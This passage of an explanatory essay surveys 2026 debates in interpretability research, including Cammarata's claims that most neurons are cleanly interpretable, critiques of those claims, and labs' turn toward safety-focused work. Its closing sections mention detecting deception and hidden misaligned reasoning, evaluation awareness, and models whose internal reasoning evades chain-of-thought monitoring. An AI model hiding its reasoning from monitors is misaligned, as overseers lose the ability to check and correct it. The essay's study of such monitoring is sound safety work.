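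In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers, including himself, misread that evidence. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained such neurons by superposition. Cammarata now thinks this neuron was responding to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

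He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting related things as it trains. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. He also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved structure but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

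Cammarata gives preliminary figures for the open language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 project, which used GPT-4 to label neurons, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how weak an activation he includes and on what counts as "one thing".

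Other researchers were less impressed. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered the essay hardly more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

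Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates how many parts have a recognisable function. Hilton's figure concerns how well anyone understands what the parts do together, and that understanding can be poor even when most of the parts are recognisable.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how many neurons a model needs at once. A companion paper from Goodfire had kept only the most strongly active neurons for each token in one model and set the rest to zero. With 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts it tested, or about 7.8%, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. The follow-up allowed the same 2.9% rise and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed.

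In each of the four families of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If 3% of those 286,000 were unexplained, as in Cammarata's figures for Qwen, each token would involve about 8,600 unexplained neurons. An explanation listing the other 277,000 would also be too long for anyone to read. The test measures only how many neurons matter, so it does not contradict Cammarata's claim about what each one does. inneratom-ai plans to test that claim separately.

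The 90% figure in Cammarata's essay is still relevant to foreign concepts, because it is a high share for a model that supposedly reasons in unfamiliar terms. But a label can sound right and still be incomplete. One neuron appeared to represent the *Titanic* along with some unrelated things, though in many of the unrelated cases it was detecting that the word "boat" came next. Korznikov and colleagues also got good labels for nearly random directions, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the model and its interpreters share a concept.

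The other weakness is the choice of models. InceptionV1 learned to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen, and Qwen learned mostly from text, so both were likely to acquire human concepts. A similar audit of AlphaZero, or of the parts of a language model involved in superhuman mathematics, would be a better test.

Labels also depend on the texts researchers examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recalls the hope, expressed in an early interpretability paper, that the field would help in "anticipating the safety problems of powerful future models". A neuron that responds to one thing in ordinary web text may respond to something else in a situation unlike any text in the sample, and unforeseen failures are most likely in such situations.

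### Why laboratories lowered their aims

While Cammarata became more optimistic about understanding whole models, the largest interpretability teams were giving this goal less priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking.

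The team now checks most of its work against proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

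This policy guards against explanations that sound good but are useless, and the disappointing results for SAEs strongly support it. It is less suited to unknown unknowns. Researchers can build a proxy task for detecting deception because they know what deception is, but they cannot build one for a failure they haven't thought of. The team does allow exploratory projects that begin from curiosity, though it recommends limiting their time and validating the results on a proxy task.

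*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. It argues that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what is really going on, and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out a computation. If this progress continued, researchers could trace an unfamiliar concept through the circuits that use it and learn what it does, even if they could not name it. Nobody has come close to doing this for a whole leading model.

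Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change of direction on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to decompose models completely into parts that people could interpret. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, partly to anticipate how training will affect later models.

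One reason for the change is that recent models do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes tools that read activations more necessary, but it may also make activations harder to interpret. A model that reasons internally doesn't have to put each step into words, most of which people know, and training can reward whatever intermediate concepts lead to the right answer.
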